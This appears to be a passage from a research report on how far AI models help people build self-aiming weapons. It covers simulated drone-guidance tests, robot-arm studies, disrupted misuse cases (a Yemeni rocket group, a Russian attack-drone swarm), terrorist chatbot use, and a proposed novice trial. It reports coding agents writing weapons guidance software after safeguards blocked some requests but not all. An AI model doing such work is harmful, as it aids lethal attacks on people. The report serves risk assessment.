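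A best-of-ten score can make an unreliable model look competent. If a model's program beats the baseline in one run out of five, and the runs are independent, the chance of beating it at least once in ten runs is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Whether the best run or the average run matters more depends on whether the user can tell good programs from bad ones. In a simulation, the scoring software identifies the best program without risking any hardware. Someone with a real drone has to test each program in flight, and may lose the drone before reaching the good one. A novice is therefore likely to get results closer to the average.

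A model that passes each sub-task separately may still fail the whole job. If it succeeded at each of five steps 90% of the time and failures were independent, it would complete all five in a row only 59% of the time. In practice, one error can cause the next. In Andon Labs' test on a real drone, Fable 5's programs were noticeably better than the baseline programs at detecting and following a person, but the faulty map led the drone into a wall.

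Anthropic and Andon Labs argued that models lacked only the ability to map, and that success at the whole task would seem sudden once a model could do it. If Bloj's report that GPT-6 Astra had passed by September is correct, they were soon proved right. The test was still undemanding, because the drones flew slowly and only inside one office with few people in it.

### Guidance software in simulation

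In September 2026, Anthropic published the solo tests closest to automated kinetic targeting hardware. It tested four Claude models and Kimi K3, an open-weight model from China, on three tasks: flying a simulated drone into a vehicle, dropping a simulated payload on a target, and reaching a destination when satellite navigation is unreliable. Each model wrote the flight software, received the results of a simulated flight, and revised the software for another flight.

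In the vehicle test, there were nine difficulty settings. A model made five separate attempts, called trials, at each setting, and each trial allowed 12 launches:

9 settings × 5 trials × 12 launches = 540 launches per model

| Model | All 540 launches | Easiest setting (parked, conspicuous vehicle) | Conspicuous vehicle moving at road speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 20% | 80% | 47% |
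| Claude Mythos Preview | 13% | 70% | 20% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 10% | 53% | 17% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 1.6% | 15% | 1.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.7% | 5% | 0% |

None of the models consistently solved the hardest settings, where hit rates were close to zero, so the overall rate depends heavily on how many hard settings Anthropic included. Opus 5 hit the parked vehicle in 48 of 60 launches, nearly half of its roughly 108 hits in the whole test. Almost all of Kimi K3's hits also came from that setting.

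#### Why 540 launches are worth fewer

The launches within a trial are not independent, because they use successive versions of the same program. If the first version is badly designed, all 12 launches may suffer. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect, the factor by which clustering reduces the effective size of a sample:

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of launches in a trial and ρ is the correlation between their results, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are always the same. With an invented correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 6.5, so the 60 launches at one setting provide about as much information as nine independent ones. Opus 5's hit rate of 47% against the moving vehicle would have a 95% confidence interval of about 34% to 60% if the 60 launches were independent. With the correlation, the interval widens to about 15% to 79%.

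Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable, because every model flew the same set of randomised scenarios. Opus 5 is clearly better than Sonnet 5 at this task. Mythos Preview may also be better than Mythos 5, but that is much less certain.

The hit rate also counts a model's early misses. If a model misses with its first six launches, fixes the fault and hits with its last six, it scores 50%, although its final program may hit every time. Someone building a weapon would use the final program, so these scores probably understate how well the finished software works in the simulation. The navigation test avoids this problem by allowing 12 flights for development and then scoring the software on five new ones.

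#### The payload and navigation tests

Scores were much higher in the payload test. Anthropic counted a flight as successful if the median drop landed within five metres of the target. With a stationary target, Opus 5 and Mythos 5 succeeded almost every time, Sonnet 5 and Mythos Preview 92% of the time, and Kimi K3 83% of the time. With a moving target, the three strongest Claude models scored between 69% and 77%, Kimi K3 scored 53%, and Sonnet 5 missed on most flights. In the hardest setting, Opus 5 scored 28% and no other model scored above 7%.

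In the navigation test, every model except Sonnet 5 could fly the route when the satellite signal was normal. When the signal dropped out, Opus 5 came within five metres of the destination on about a third of its flights, while Kimi K3 ended up more than 100 metres away. No model succeeded in the hardest setting.

The open-weight model's gap varied by test. Kimi K3 hit the vehicle less than a tenth as often as Opus 5, but it was fairly close to the best models on the simplest payload task. Anthropic warns against relying on this gap for safety, since open-weight models will eventually close it. No results for newer models on these three tests appear to have been published, so the scores cover only models available by early September.

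#### A floor or a ceiling

Anthropic thinks the results are "better interpreted as a floor rather than a ceiling". The models had no internet access, no complete program to adapt and no human partner, and Anthropic judges that a person with web access could have corrected many of the weaker models' mistakes. That is reasonable for a skilled partner, but a novice might not notice the mistakes. Some of the biology participants followed a model's wrong advice without realising it.

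The simulation also provided things that a novice would have to supply. The drone always worked, each launch produced a full record of what had happened, and crashes did no damage. The scores are therefore not a lower bound on the chance that a novice ends up with a working device. They may well be a lower bound on the quality of the software alone, although the simplified graphics make it hard to be sure.

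### Moving robots directly

In the drone tests, the models wrote programs that flew the drone. Other researchers have had models choose a robot's movements directly. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study from July, gave 12 models a simulated robot arm and 40 kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove. Each model made 200 attempts and succeeded in between 0% and 5.5% of them. No model got a simulated humanoid robot to stand up from the ground.

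The models did much better when they supervised a separate program already trained to move the arm. But on the standard tasks, that program did better alone than with any of the language models overruling it. A simple pointing tool raised Mythos Preview's success rate on ten of the tasks from 6% to 32%. Berman and colleagues conclude that testing a model in isolation will understate what it can do with good tools.

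GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, did far better. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 42 simulated tasks, with 50 attempts at each. Astra completed 22.5% of the 2,100 attempts, while the best of 40 specialised robot-control programs completed 19.3%. Two other language models scored below 2% with the same controls. The comparison slightly favours Astra, because the language models received written descriptions of the tasks that the specialised programs did not. Astra's results varied widely between tasks. It completed 60% of attempts at some tasks that the specialised programs could hardly do, but none at another where the best specialised program succeeded 90% of the time. It was weak at precise work and at handling moving objects.

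Jia, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested Astra on real robot arms in *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation*. It succeeded at least 80% of the time in seven of eight set-ups, which included assembling parts and stacking blocks. They made only five or ten attempts at each, and even ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%. Successful attempts were also slow and expensive, taking 11 to 51 minutes on average, depending on the task, and costing $7 to $24 in model fees. A streamlined version cut the time by more than half on the tasks where the researchers tried it.

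Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, tested nine models on the same make of arm and got weaker results. Each model had 20 attempts at each of six tasks, such as stacking bowls and putting the cap on a pen. The best average score was 48.4%, including partial credit, which was given because models rarely finished a whole task.

The studies differ mainly in what they let the model do. The same model can look weak or strong depending on the time and tools it has, as Astra's results illustrate.

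| Study | Robot | What Astra could do | Result for Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Simulated arms | Choose movements, with up to 100 model calls | Completed 22.5% of attempts |
| Leet and colleagues | Real arms | Choose movements, with up to 40 actions | Average score of 42.5% at high reasoning effort, with partial credit |
| Jia and colleagues | Real arms | Choose movements and write its own programs, for up to two hours | Completed at least 80% of attempts in seven of eight set-ups |

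The tasks also differed, so the table does not isolate the effect of the tools. But a statement such as "Astra succeeds 22% of the time" means little without the conditions of the test. A user who can wait an hour may get much more from a model than a study that allows only a few actions would suggest.

#### Results since September

*The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* includes several models released after Anthropic's guidance tests. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored highest, but it was effectively tied with Claude Opus 5.5, which scored only 0.13 percentage points lower. Between July and October 2026, the record score doubled every 53.9 days (95% interval 36.1 to 59.5 days).

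That trend can continue for at most one more doubling, which would take the record from 48.4% to 97%, just below the 100% maximum. The estimate also depends on the few models that set records over about three months. Another weakness is that GPT-6 Astra graded every attempt from video, including its own.

The models almost certainly improved, though. On four of the same tasks, *Inspect Robots* found that Astra scored 33 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released 57 days earlier, and that Opus 5.5 scored 24 points higher than Opus 5. The two papers share several researchers and a robot, so neither independently confirms the other.

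These results are only loosely related to home-built weapons. A builder would seldom need a language model to choose every movement, because an ordinary program can do that much faster. Models that control robot arms could one day do some of the assembly that Smith could not, but only for someone who owns a suitable robot arm.

### Simulation against reality

Models can perform worse on real machines than in simulation. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study from the South Korean company NAVER, tested models steering drones towards a target in simulation and in real flight. Gemini 3.7 Flash succeeded 64% of the time in simulation and 45% in real flight, while Opus 5 succeeded 46% of the time in simulation and 30% in real flight.

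With only 20 real flights per model, neither decline is statistically significant on its own (p is between 0.10 and 0.15 for both). Gemini's decline was much sharper with moving targets, where it succeeded in about half of its simulated runs and none of its ten real flights. With stationary targets, it did slightly better in real flight than in simulation. A small model the researchers trained specially for the task succeeded more often overall in real flight (55%) than in simulation (31%).

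Across five models and four types of task, the rank correlation between simulated and real success was 0.57, where 1 means identical rankings. Simulated results account for about a third of the variation in the real rankings. Some of the rest is noise, since each combination of model and task had only five real flights. Simulation can therefore roughly rank models, but it gives a poor estimate of how often a model will succeed in real flights.

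Real tests also reveal failures that simulations can miss. Zhang and colleagues stopped testing Astra on real arms because it repeatedly made unsafe movements, some of which damaged equipment. In the real-world part of *Claude plays robotics*, no model could steer a robot dog once around an office corridor, and Grok 4.1 Fast headed for a glass door because its target was reflected in it. Berman and colleagues paused some of their simulations while waiting for the models' decisions. Keeping a legged robot upright would take about 83 decisions a second, and the models made one every few seconds, so the scores from paused simulations are a best case.

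Anthropic's guidance tests have no real-world counterpart. Anthropic argues that they are still useful because stronger models do better on them and because its misuse investigators have found people using Claude for similar work. The better scores of stronger models support using the tests to compare models, but a simulated hit rate of 80% does not mean a real drone would hit 80% of the time. A real drone could do better or worse, because the simulation was simpler than reality in some ways and harder in others.

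### Anthropic's part in the tests

Anthropic produced or co-produced four of the main tests: the repeat of Project Fetch, *Project Pilot*, the guidance tests and *Claude plays robotics*. It designed, ran and scored the guidance tests, and its own models ranked highest. The comparison included no models from OpenAI or Google, so it cannot show that Claude is better than all other models at these tasks.

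Striking results help Anthropic sell its models and persuade people to take the risks of AI seriously. They also help it defend its new classifiers for countering weapons work and argue for protecting democracies' lead in computer chips, as it does in the publication that reports the guidance tests. But Anthropic also published many failures, including the hard settings that no model solved and the drone that flew into a wall.

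Drone-Bench is more independent than the others. Andon Labs consulted Anthropic on the design but ran the tests itself. It did not give Anthropic access to the benchmark, which makes it hard for Anthropic to train its models to do well on it.

The groups outside Anthropic broadly confirm that newer models are much better at operating machines, but not that Claude leads. In Park and colleagues' simulations, Opus 5 came fourth of ten models, behind two Google models and one OpenAI model. On the real arms, Opus 5.5 tied with a Google model. No outside group appears to have repeated the guidance tests. Publishing the simulator would let others check the scores, but weapons developers could also use it to practise.

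### From a solo score to a novice's chances

Anthropic says that its guidance tests do not measure uplift directly, and the same is true of every test in this group. Getting from a solo score to uplift requires several further numbers. Suppose that a device works only if the software works and the builder also manages everything else, including materials, assembly and testing. Let s be the chance of getting working software and r the chance of managing the rest once the software works. With 0 for the situation without a model and 1 for the situation with one:

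Uplift = s₁r₁ − s₀r₀

A solo test provides evidence about only one term in the formula, s₁. In the table's invented figures, a model raises the chance of working software from 30% to 90%.

| Chance of managing the rest | Success without a model | Success with a model | Ratio | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, with or without a model | 1.5% | 4.5% | 3 | 3 points |
| 50%, with or without a model | 15% | 45% | 3 | 30 points |
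| 5% without a model, 20% with one | 1.5% | 18% | 12 | 16.5 points |

The first two rows could come from the same model with the same solo score, although the uplift is ten times as large in one as in the other. If the model helps only with the software, the ratio stays at 3 because it depends only on the software. Researchers could therefore use a solo score to help estimate the ratio if they knew how often novices get working software without a model. The number of extra devices would still depend on the rest of the work.

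The unaided chance, s₀, is not zero, because hobbyists have been sharing tracking programs for years. If novices can download what they need, even a model that scores perfectly working alone would add little to their chance of success. But a novice who has a program may still be unable to make it work on a particular machine. In Project Fetch, the team without Claude never got its robot to detect the ball, a task Opus 4.7 later completed in a few minutes. For people who cannot program at all, s₀ is probably lower.

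A novice's chance of success with a model, s₁, may also differ from the model's solo score. It could be higher, because a person can search the web, ask a friend or try another model. It could also be much lower, as it was for members of the public who asked models for medical advice. The drop may be smaller with coding agents, which can run their own programs and read the errors without waiting for the user to describe them. In the repeat of Project Fetch, the researcher hardly had to tell the model anything.

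That advantage is smaller with a home-built machine, because the agent again depends on the user to notice and describe physical faults. Testing is also harder, because a person with a single home-built drone has no replacement if it crashes. In the guidance tests, a model could crash 11 drones and still launch a twelfth.

A novice using Claude might also not get the help that the solo tests measured, because Anthropic's new classifiers are meant to block weapons work. Someone running Kimi K3 on their own hardware would avoid those classifiers but would have a weaker model.

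The solo tests provide fairly strong evidence that, for commercial robots and drones that already work, the best models can now write much of the software that used to require a programmer, and the gaps are closing within months. A person who owns such a machine needs less skill to make it find and follow something than in 2025. The evidence is much weaker for a device that a novice has to build, because nobody in these tests built one. Every robot and drone either arrived in working order or existed only in a simulation, so the tests don't measure whether a model improves a novice's chance of completing the rest of the build.

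## Weapons work discovered on live AI services

In September 2026, Anthropic published its guidance-software tests and also described people who had used Claude in real weapons projects. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse the company found and stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The report adds conventional weapons as a category since the previous report, in November 2025, and describes six cases, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. None of the six involved Fable or Mythos, Anthropic's strongest models.

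Unlike volunteers in a trial, these users had their own reasons for pursuing their projects, but nearly all of them seem to have been skilled in their field before they started using Claude.

### Six cases

| Who, in Anthropic's assessment | Apparent skill beforehand | What Claude did | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weapons-engineering group in northern Yemen | Expertise in the hardware | Wrote guidance software for rockets and missiles | One test launch, apparently a failure |
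| Someone associated with a Chinese defence manufacturer | Knowledge of naval weapons and military purchasing | Drafted a specification and a 200-page proposal for an anti-torpedo weapon, and wrote parts of its fire-control software | Documents and partial software |
| A small team in Russia, probably freelancers | Civilian and military software work | Wrote software for a swarm of attack drones | Simulation, with some code on real circuit boards |
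| A military-industrial researcher in China | Defence research | Built software for planning attacks on radars and air defences | Twelve successive versions |
| A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau | Professional purchasing | Found suppliers and drafted tender documents | Orders and contracts, for end customers that Anthropic could not always link to the Russian government or defence industry |
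| The editor of a defence-intelligence publication in China, leading a team of three | Professional analysis | Researched foreign microwave weapons and drafted briefings | Finished briefings, including a 23-page report |

Anthropic banned the accounts in every case and used what it learned to adjust its safeguards. It also passed information about the Yemen group to government and industry partners, and set up extra monitoring in case the last two users opened new accounts.

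Only three of the projects involved a weapon that aims or steers itself: the rocket, the anti-torpedo system and the drone swarm. The air-defence software was a planning tool that ranked targets and assigned aircraft to jam them, so people would still have had to carry out the attack. Partway through the project, its user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. The last two users produced no weapons software.

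In a case from the report's section on hacking, a group that Anthropic connects with Russian state espionage used Claude throughout a campaign in which the group stole the complete software development kit for a drone's vision system. The group then spent several days working out how the system was built. None of the trials or solo tests measures how much a model helps people steal existing targeting software.

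### The guided rocket in Yemen

The Yemen group was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of other missiles. It used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in place of human software engineers. Its members ran several copies at once, assigning one to write code, another to do research and a third to review the first one's code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all.

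The group eventually test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, because within hours the group was asking Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic doesn't give the cause, which could have been Claude's software, the group's hardware or something else. Anthropic has no evidence that the group ever fielded a working weapon.

The phrase "in place of human software engineers" could mean that the group had no programmers, in which case Claude may have made the project possible, or that it had some and Claude let them do more work or do it sooner. Anthropic says that the people in the four weapons-development cases already had expertise in the hardware, which is compatible with both readings. Even if the group had no programmers, it knew what guidance software had to do and how to test it, and a beginner would need help with those things too.

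The bans may not have ended the project. Anthropic says that banning every account it could link to these groups "shut down the whole operation", but that can only refer to the activity it could see. The Yemen group had already built simulation tools that work offline and without Claude. In one of the report's biology cases, the operator of a banned network returned to Anthropic's service within days.

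### The Russian drone swarm

Of the six projects, the Russian team's is the closest to automated aiming and firing hardware. The team wanted a swarm of attack drones that could choose targets, including people, and detonate without anyone's approval. They began in mid-May 2026, at most three and a half months before the end of the period that Anthropic's report covers. Claude Code wrote and tested the central software, including the parts that coordinated the drones and steered each one at the end of its flight.

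They also trained a separate vision program on footage from the war in Ukraine, with targets labelled "enemy" or "friendly". Giving a program those two labels is much easier than getting it to apply them correctly in combat. Bondar of CSIS has said such software cannot tell a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, and Anthropic reports no result that contradicts her.

The team ran its software in simulation and loaded some of it onto real circuit boards, which is further than any of Anthropic's own guidance tests went. Anthropic doesn't describe a finished drone flying, and there is no evidence that anyone has used the swarm in the war. The demonstrations used a real location in Ukraine's Donetsk region as the target, so the intended use is fairly clear.

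Anthropic believes the team was not part of the Russian state, although its members claimed to have state funding and had ties to a university with a federal research centre. They used eight of their nine accounts only for ordinary freelance work. They sold software for a living, so they were not novices and might have written a simpler version themselves. In 2024 Wenus and Lukoszko needed only a few hours to make one drone chase people. Coordinating a swarm is much harder, and Claude may have made it feasible for a team this small, but the team might also have reached the same stage by Christmas without it.

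### No beginners among the builders

None of the people in the four weapons-development cases appears to have been a novice. Anthropic writes that they used Claude to improve software for hardware "with which they already had expertise". The other two users were experienced in purchasing and intelligence analysis, and neither was building anything.

That does not show that Claude has no novice users. The four development cases were not a random sample of everyone who used Claude for such work, because Anthropic picked them for being notable. Even if they had been, novices could make up as much as 53% of those users at the 95% confidence level (1 − 0.05^¼).

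In the report's section on hacking, Anthropic argues that sophisticated attacks "no longer require sophisticated attackers", because individuals with Claude ran campaigns that would have required many skilled people a year earlier. It makes no claim this strong about the skill needed for weapons work. One likely reason is that hacking happens entirely on computers, whereas the Yemen group had to launch a rocket to find out whether its work was any good.

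### Speed, scale and depth

Anthropic defines uplift as "how much more harm was caused with AI versus without AI". The formula for uplift used in trials makes the same kind of comparison. In its discussion of hacking, the company judges uplift by how fast a group works, how many targets or tasks it can take on, and how far it can get into each one. For the weapons cases, it also uses diagrams that show which stages of an engineering project Claude contributed to and how mature the result was.

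These cases describe what people did with Claude, and investigators have no control group. When Anthropic says that the anti-torpedo user shortened his development time, it is comparing his actual progress with an estimate of how long such work normally takes. The estimate may be good, since drafting a 200-page proposal by hand is slow, but it is expert judgement, and in the biology trial experts were badly wrong about how many beginners would finish.

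The method is clearer in another case from the report, in which Anthropic's classifiers had confined a bird-flu researcher to the company's weakest models. Investigators read the conversations and concluded that Claude had given mainly "clerical assistance", based on what the researcher had asked for and what those models can do. Readers can't check that conclusion without the conversations, which Anthropic has good reasons to keep private.

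A model can also speed up work much more than it raises the chance of success. Suppose, with invented figures, that a team of engineers has a 90% chance of finishing a guidance program and needs a year to do it. With a model, the chance rises to 95% and the time falls to three months. The team works four times as fast, but its chance of success has risen by only five points. A beginner whose chance rises from zero to 5% gains the same five points, but a measure of speed would miss that gain because he would never have finished without the model.

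Saving labour can still be dangerous. The hypothetical team can now attempt four programs a year instead of one, which raises its expected output from 0.9 to 3.8. Almost all of that increase comes from the extra attempts, so a trial with a fixed number of attempts would miss it. This may be the more important effect for an armed group that already has engineers and a workshop, but it is little evidence of whether a person without them could build anything.

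### What attackers ask chatbots

Terrorism researchers generally study people who are less well equipped than a missile programme. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism's *“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (2026) identifies at least eleven extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. Police in Montreal, for example, arrested a teenager in late August on suspicion of planning a school attack and allege that he may have used AI to plan it. This count shows that some plotters use chatbots, which is unsurprising now that so many people do. To estimate uplift, researchers would also need to know how plotters without chatbots fared.

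Even after a successful attack, it is hard to judge how much a language model helped. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports a finding by Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that monitors extremists online, that an al-Qaeda-aligned group used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the deadly explosion in New Delhi in November 2025. People made bombs long before chatbots existed, so the group might have found what it needed elsewhere. The case also involved explosives, not automated aiming.

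The most detailed research comes from Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge, who conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that both of the group's main factions used AI for help with weapons, planning and post-mission reviews, which contradicts the common view that jihadists have been slow to adopt it. Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning* reports that fighters asked how to use captured weapons and improve explosives delivered by drone. ADF Magazine quotes Juelich's finding that the group had specialised AI units and trained its members to use AI.

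The people Juelich interviewed were also mid-level commanders and technical specialists, not novices working alone. They had last been involved in 2024, so they described much weaker models than today's. They were recalling events from a year or more earlier, and few of them could have known which successes they owed to a chatbot.

One of them told Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," according to the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026). But the same study also describes how 18 fighters died while practising a motorcycle jump on a chatbot's advice, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*. If they would not have tried the jump otherwise, the uplift from the advice was negative. The deaths also show why frequent use and enthusiasm are poor evidence that a model makes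 people more capable.

Drones come up repeatedly in this research, but self-aiming weapons do not appear to. The nearest case is in West Africa. DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) reports that researchers believe the al-Qaeda affiliate JNIM used AI to help modify drones there. Modifying a drone is the kind of hands-on work that Smith failed at, so the case would be valuable if anyone could establish who did the work and what they already knew. However, a modified drone may still have a human pilot, and Islamic State was modifying drones in Mosul years before today's chatbots existed.

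Broekaert and Clarke, who study how terrorists innovate, draw on a theory by Audrey Kurth Cronin that helps explain the pattern. According to the theory, violent extremists typically adopt technology that is cheap, simple to use, easy to conceal and sold ready-made. Chatbots fit that description very well and consumer drones fit most of it, but a home-built machine that picks its own targets does not, at least while building one takes months. If models made such a machine easy to build, the theory would predict more interest from extremists.

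Tests of what chatbots will answer are weaker evidence. Tech Against Terrorism put terrorism-related requests to 27 models, and ICCT reports that a third of them gave answers the testers judged useful to terrorists. By October, CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* was reporting that three in five models had failed the organisation's safety test. The two figures do not show that models are getting worse unless the questions, the models and the pass mark stayed the same. Nobody tried to carry out the advice, and it could have been wrong, like the instructions about materials that the biology participants followed.

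Security services have not yet reported a dramatic change in the terrorist threat. *In Their Eyes* (Lecerf, Vlagyimirova and colleagues, 2026) analysed 41 official reports from 23 EU countries and found the overall threat "persistent rather than fundamentally transformed". Most of those reports came out in 2025, so they could not reflect any effect of this year's models.

### Little from other companies

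No other AI company appears to have published comparable weapons cases. OpenAI's disclosures this year have mostly concerned propaganda. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), from June, describes two Chinese social media campaigns. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), from August, and *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October, also cover influence operations. The summary of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, lists six developments, all involving hacking, propaganda or illicit access to models.

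OpenAI has cut off at least one weapons builder, the engineer with the talking rifle, but he had shown his machine publicly online. The difference between the companies may lie in where their investigators look. Weapons developers seem unlikely to use only Claude, especially since OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that people the company investigates sometimes use different models at different stages of their work. If weapons developers do the same, each company sees only part of a project and may not know what a harmless-looking piece of software is for.

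### Who gets caught and who gets published

Anthropic says that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. For weapons, that choice probably overrepresents professionals. Suppose that in one year 500 beginners and 20 professional groups ask Claude for help with weapons. Claude refuses the beginners' crude requests, and most of the beginners give up. Investigators find ten of the professional groups and publish the six most striking cases. The published cases then include no beginners, although beginners made up 96% of those who tried.

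The invented example depends on beginners being easy to spot, but only some are. Anthropic notes in its biology section that users who openly state a harmful purpose are often unsophisticated. But a beginner who asks how to make a toy turret follow a person would look like any other hobbyist, and may be one. The Moscow procurement manager was similarly hard to detect because each of his requests looked mundane.

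Five of the six cases involved users in China or Russia, where Anthropic does not allow people to use Claude. These users were breaking its rules before they asked about weapons, which gives investigators another reason to examine their accounts. This may partly explain why the cases are concentrated in those two countries, and the concentration is no guide to how much weapons work people do with Claude elsewhere.

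Anthropic has published some totals for other kinds of misuse but none for weapons, so nobody outside the company can tell how many investigations produced the six cases. It based a separate study of hacking on 832 accounts that it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026. For biology, it searched 30 days of activity associated with adversarial states' institutions and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

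If several companies did publish totals, statisticians could estimate how many users all of them had missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way by marking and releasing one catch, then counting how many marked animals turn up in a second. If one company found 20 weapons projects, another found 15, and five appeared in both sets, the estimated total would be 20 × 15 ÷ 5, or 60. The method assumes that every project used both services and that each company found its cases independently. Companies now alert each other to cases, which is sensible for security but makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

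Such a calculation would leave out people who run a model on their own computers. The Chinese air-defence researcher connected his software to a model on an internal network, and Anthropic knows this only because he also used Claude. OpenAI's June report repeats its earlier finding that China's covert online operations emphasise locally run open-weight models. These models are no longer weak, since Kimi K3 came fairly close to the best Claude models on the simplest of the simulated payload tasks. If tighter controls on commercial services push weapons developers towards open-weight models, the number of published cases could fall while the amount of weapons work stays the same.

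## How to design a trial that would answer the question

A randomized trial could provide the comparison that misuse reports lack. For a home-built aiming device, researchers could recruit about 420 novices, nearly three times the 153 in the biology laboratory study, and give them eight weeks to build a harmless robot instead of a weapon.

### Choosing the novices

The trial should take adults with no job, course or serious hobby in programming, electronics, mechanical work or robotics. People misjudge their own skill, so the researchers should also give a short practical test, such as explaining a few lines of code and finding the fault in a simple toy, and exclude anyone who does well. These criteria would exclude mechanics who cannot program and web developers who have never used a drill. Those people should be studied in a separate trial, because testing whether a benefit differs between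 groups takes about four times as many people as testing for an overall benefit, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*.

Requiring a minimum level of skill is harder to justify. Gupta and colleagues excluded people with no relevant training from three of their four attack types, reasoning that they could not act on a model's guidance. Part of the purpose of a hardware trial is to find out whether such people can.

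Skill with chatbots also matters, so the researchers would measure it before assigning anyone, then randomize beginners and regular users separately to give every group a similar mix. A chatbot course of a week or two would be better than the biology trial's four hours at representing a determined person who has had months to practise.

### Three arms, and perhaps a fourth

Trial designers call each group that gets the same treatment an arm. This trial needs three:

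1. the internet only
2. the internet and a public model
3. the internet, the same model and a human mentor

Everyone would get the same laptop, workshop and budget. The mentor, an engineer, would answer questions for one hour a week but never touch the robot. Comparing the second arm with the first would estimate the model's uplift. Comparing the third with the second would show what the mentor adds when the novice already has a model, which nobody could work out from Smith's drone.

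These arms cannot show how well novices would do with a mentor but no model. Measuring that would take a fourth arm, with the internet and a mentor, and about 140 more people. The extra arm would be worth the money because it would show whether a model can replace a mentor or only supplement one.

Blocking chatbots on the study laptops would not stop people in the first arm from using them on their phones. Some of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested an "amnesty" at the end, when participants could admit to cheating without penalty. If a fraction c of the first arm uses a model as effectively as the second arm does, the measured difference shrinks by that fraction, and the trial needs about 1 ÷ (1 − c)² times as many people to detect it. With 10% cheating, that is 23% more people.

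### A robot that follows a ball

Each participant would assemble a small wheeled robot that finds a coloured ball and follows it around a room at walking pace. The robot would have no firing or striking stage. Romero-Severson and colleagues list five properties of a good test task, in order of importance.

| Property | Meaning | The ball robot |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | No likely mistake creates a hazard | Yes, if it is light and slow |
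| Resolving | Hardly anyone succeeds without a model | Unknown until a pilot study |
| Representative | Resembles what the person of concern would do | Partly |
| Segmented | People can try later steps after failing earlier ones | Yes, with a borrowed robot |
| Objective | The result does not depend on an observer's opinion | Yes, if a camera measures it |

The second property can conflict with getting a useful result. If hardly anyone succeeds unaided, a large uplift is easy to see, but a slightly harder task might defeat everyone in every arm. A success rate of about 5% without a model is a reasonable target. Researchers would have to pilot the task to find the right difficulty, and a small pilot would not be enough. If two of 30 pilot participants succeeded, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 21%. Hong and colleagues, whose biology trial had a much lower unaided success rate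 than planned, recommend larger pilots or longer trials.

### Deciding who succeeded

At the end of the eight weeks, each robot would get three runs in a room its builder had never seen. It would pass if, in at least two runs, it found the ball within two minutes and then stayed within a metre of it for one minute. An overhead camera could measure this. Anyone who rules on a doubtful run should not know which arm the builder was in, since a judge who expects the model to help may be more generous to builders who had it. In the biology trial, two coordinators who knew the assignments collected the samples, then passed them to the graders in mixed batches.

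The researchers should count all participants in their assigned arm, including people who gave up or never opened the chatbot. Leaving out those who quit would bias the comparison if, for example, access to a model led less able people to stay.

Recording whether each participant's robot drives on command, detects the ball and turns towards it would show where people got stuck. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends separate measures for finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure. To test troubleshooting, staff could give participants identical robots with the same hidden fault and record how many find it. After the deadline, participants whose own robots did not move could try the later steps on a working one, but their main result would still be a failure.

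The trial should also record hours worked, money spent and help from other people. A model that leaves the success rate unchanged but halves the time and money needed would still make such projects more attractive. Averages that include only the people who succeed can mislead. Suppose that five people without a model each finish in 100 hours. With a model, those five would each finish in 80 hours, and ten slower people who would otherwise have failed would each finish in 150. The average time among finishers would rise from 100 hours to 127, although the model slowed nobody down. The researchers can avoid this by averaging over all participants and counting the full time limit for those who did not finish.

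### What the proxy leaves out

A ball on a flat floor is in plain sight, a wheeled robot tolerates more mistakes than Smith's drone, and the builder can buy everything openly and ask anyone for advice. A positive result would show that a model helps novices build a machine that senses something and follows it. The uplift for a weapon could be smaller if the stages the trial leaves out stop most people, or if models refuse to help with them. It could also be larger, because an attacker may keep working for a year.

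One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees warned that finding no uplift on one pathway does not rule out uplift on pathways nobody studied.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose a way to test how good a proxy task is. Experts would score each task on 18 features, such as complexity, time needed and programming, and a formula would use the scores to calculate how similar two tasks are. Researchers would then measure uplift on many pairs of tasks and check whether similar tasks show similar uplift. In an illustration with made-up values, a proxy with a similarity of 0.78 has an 88% chance of being valid.

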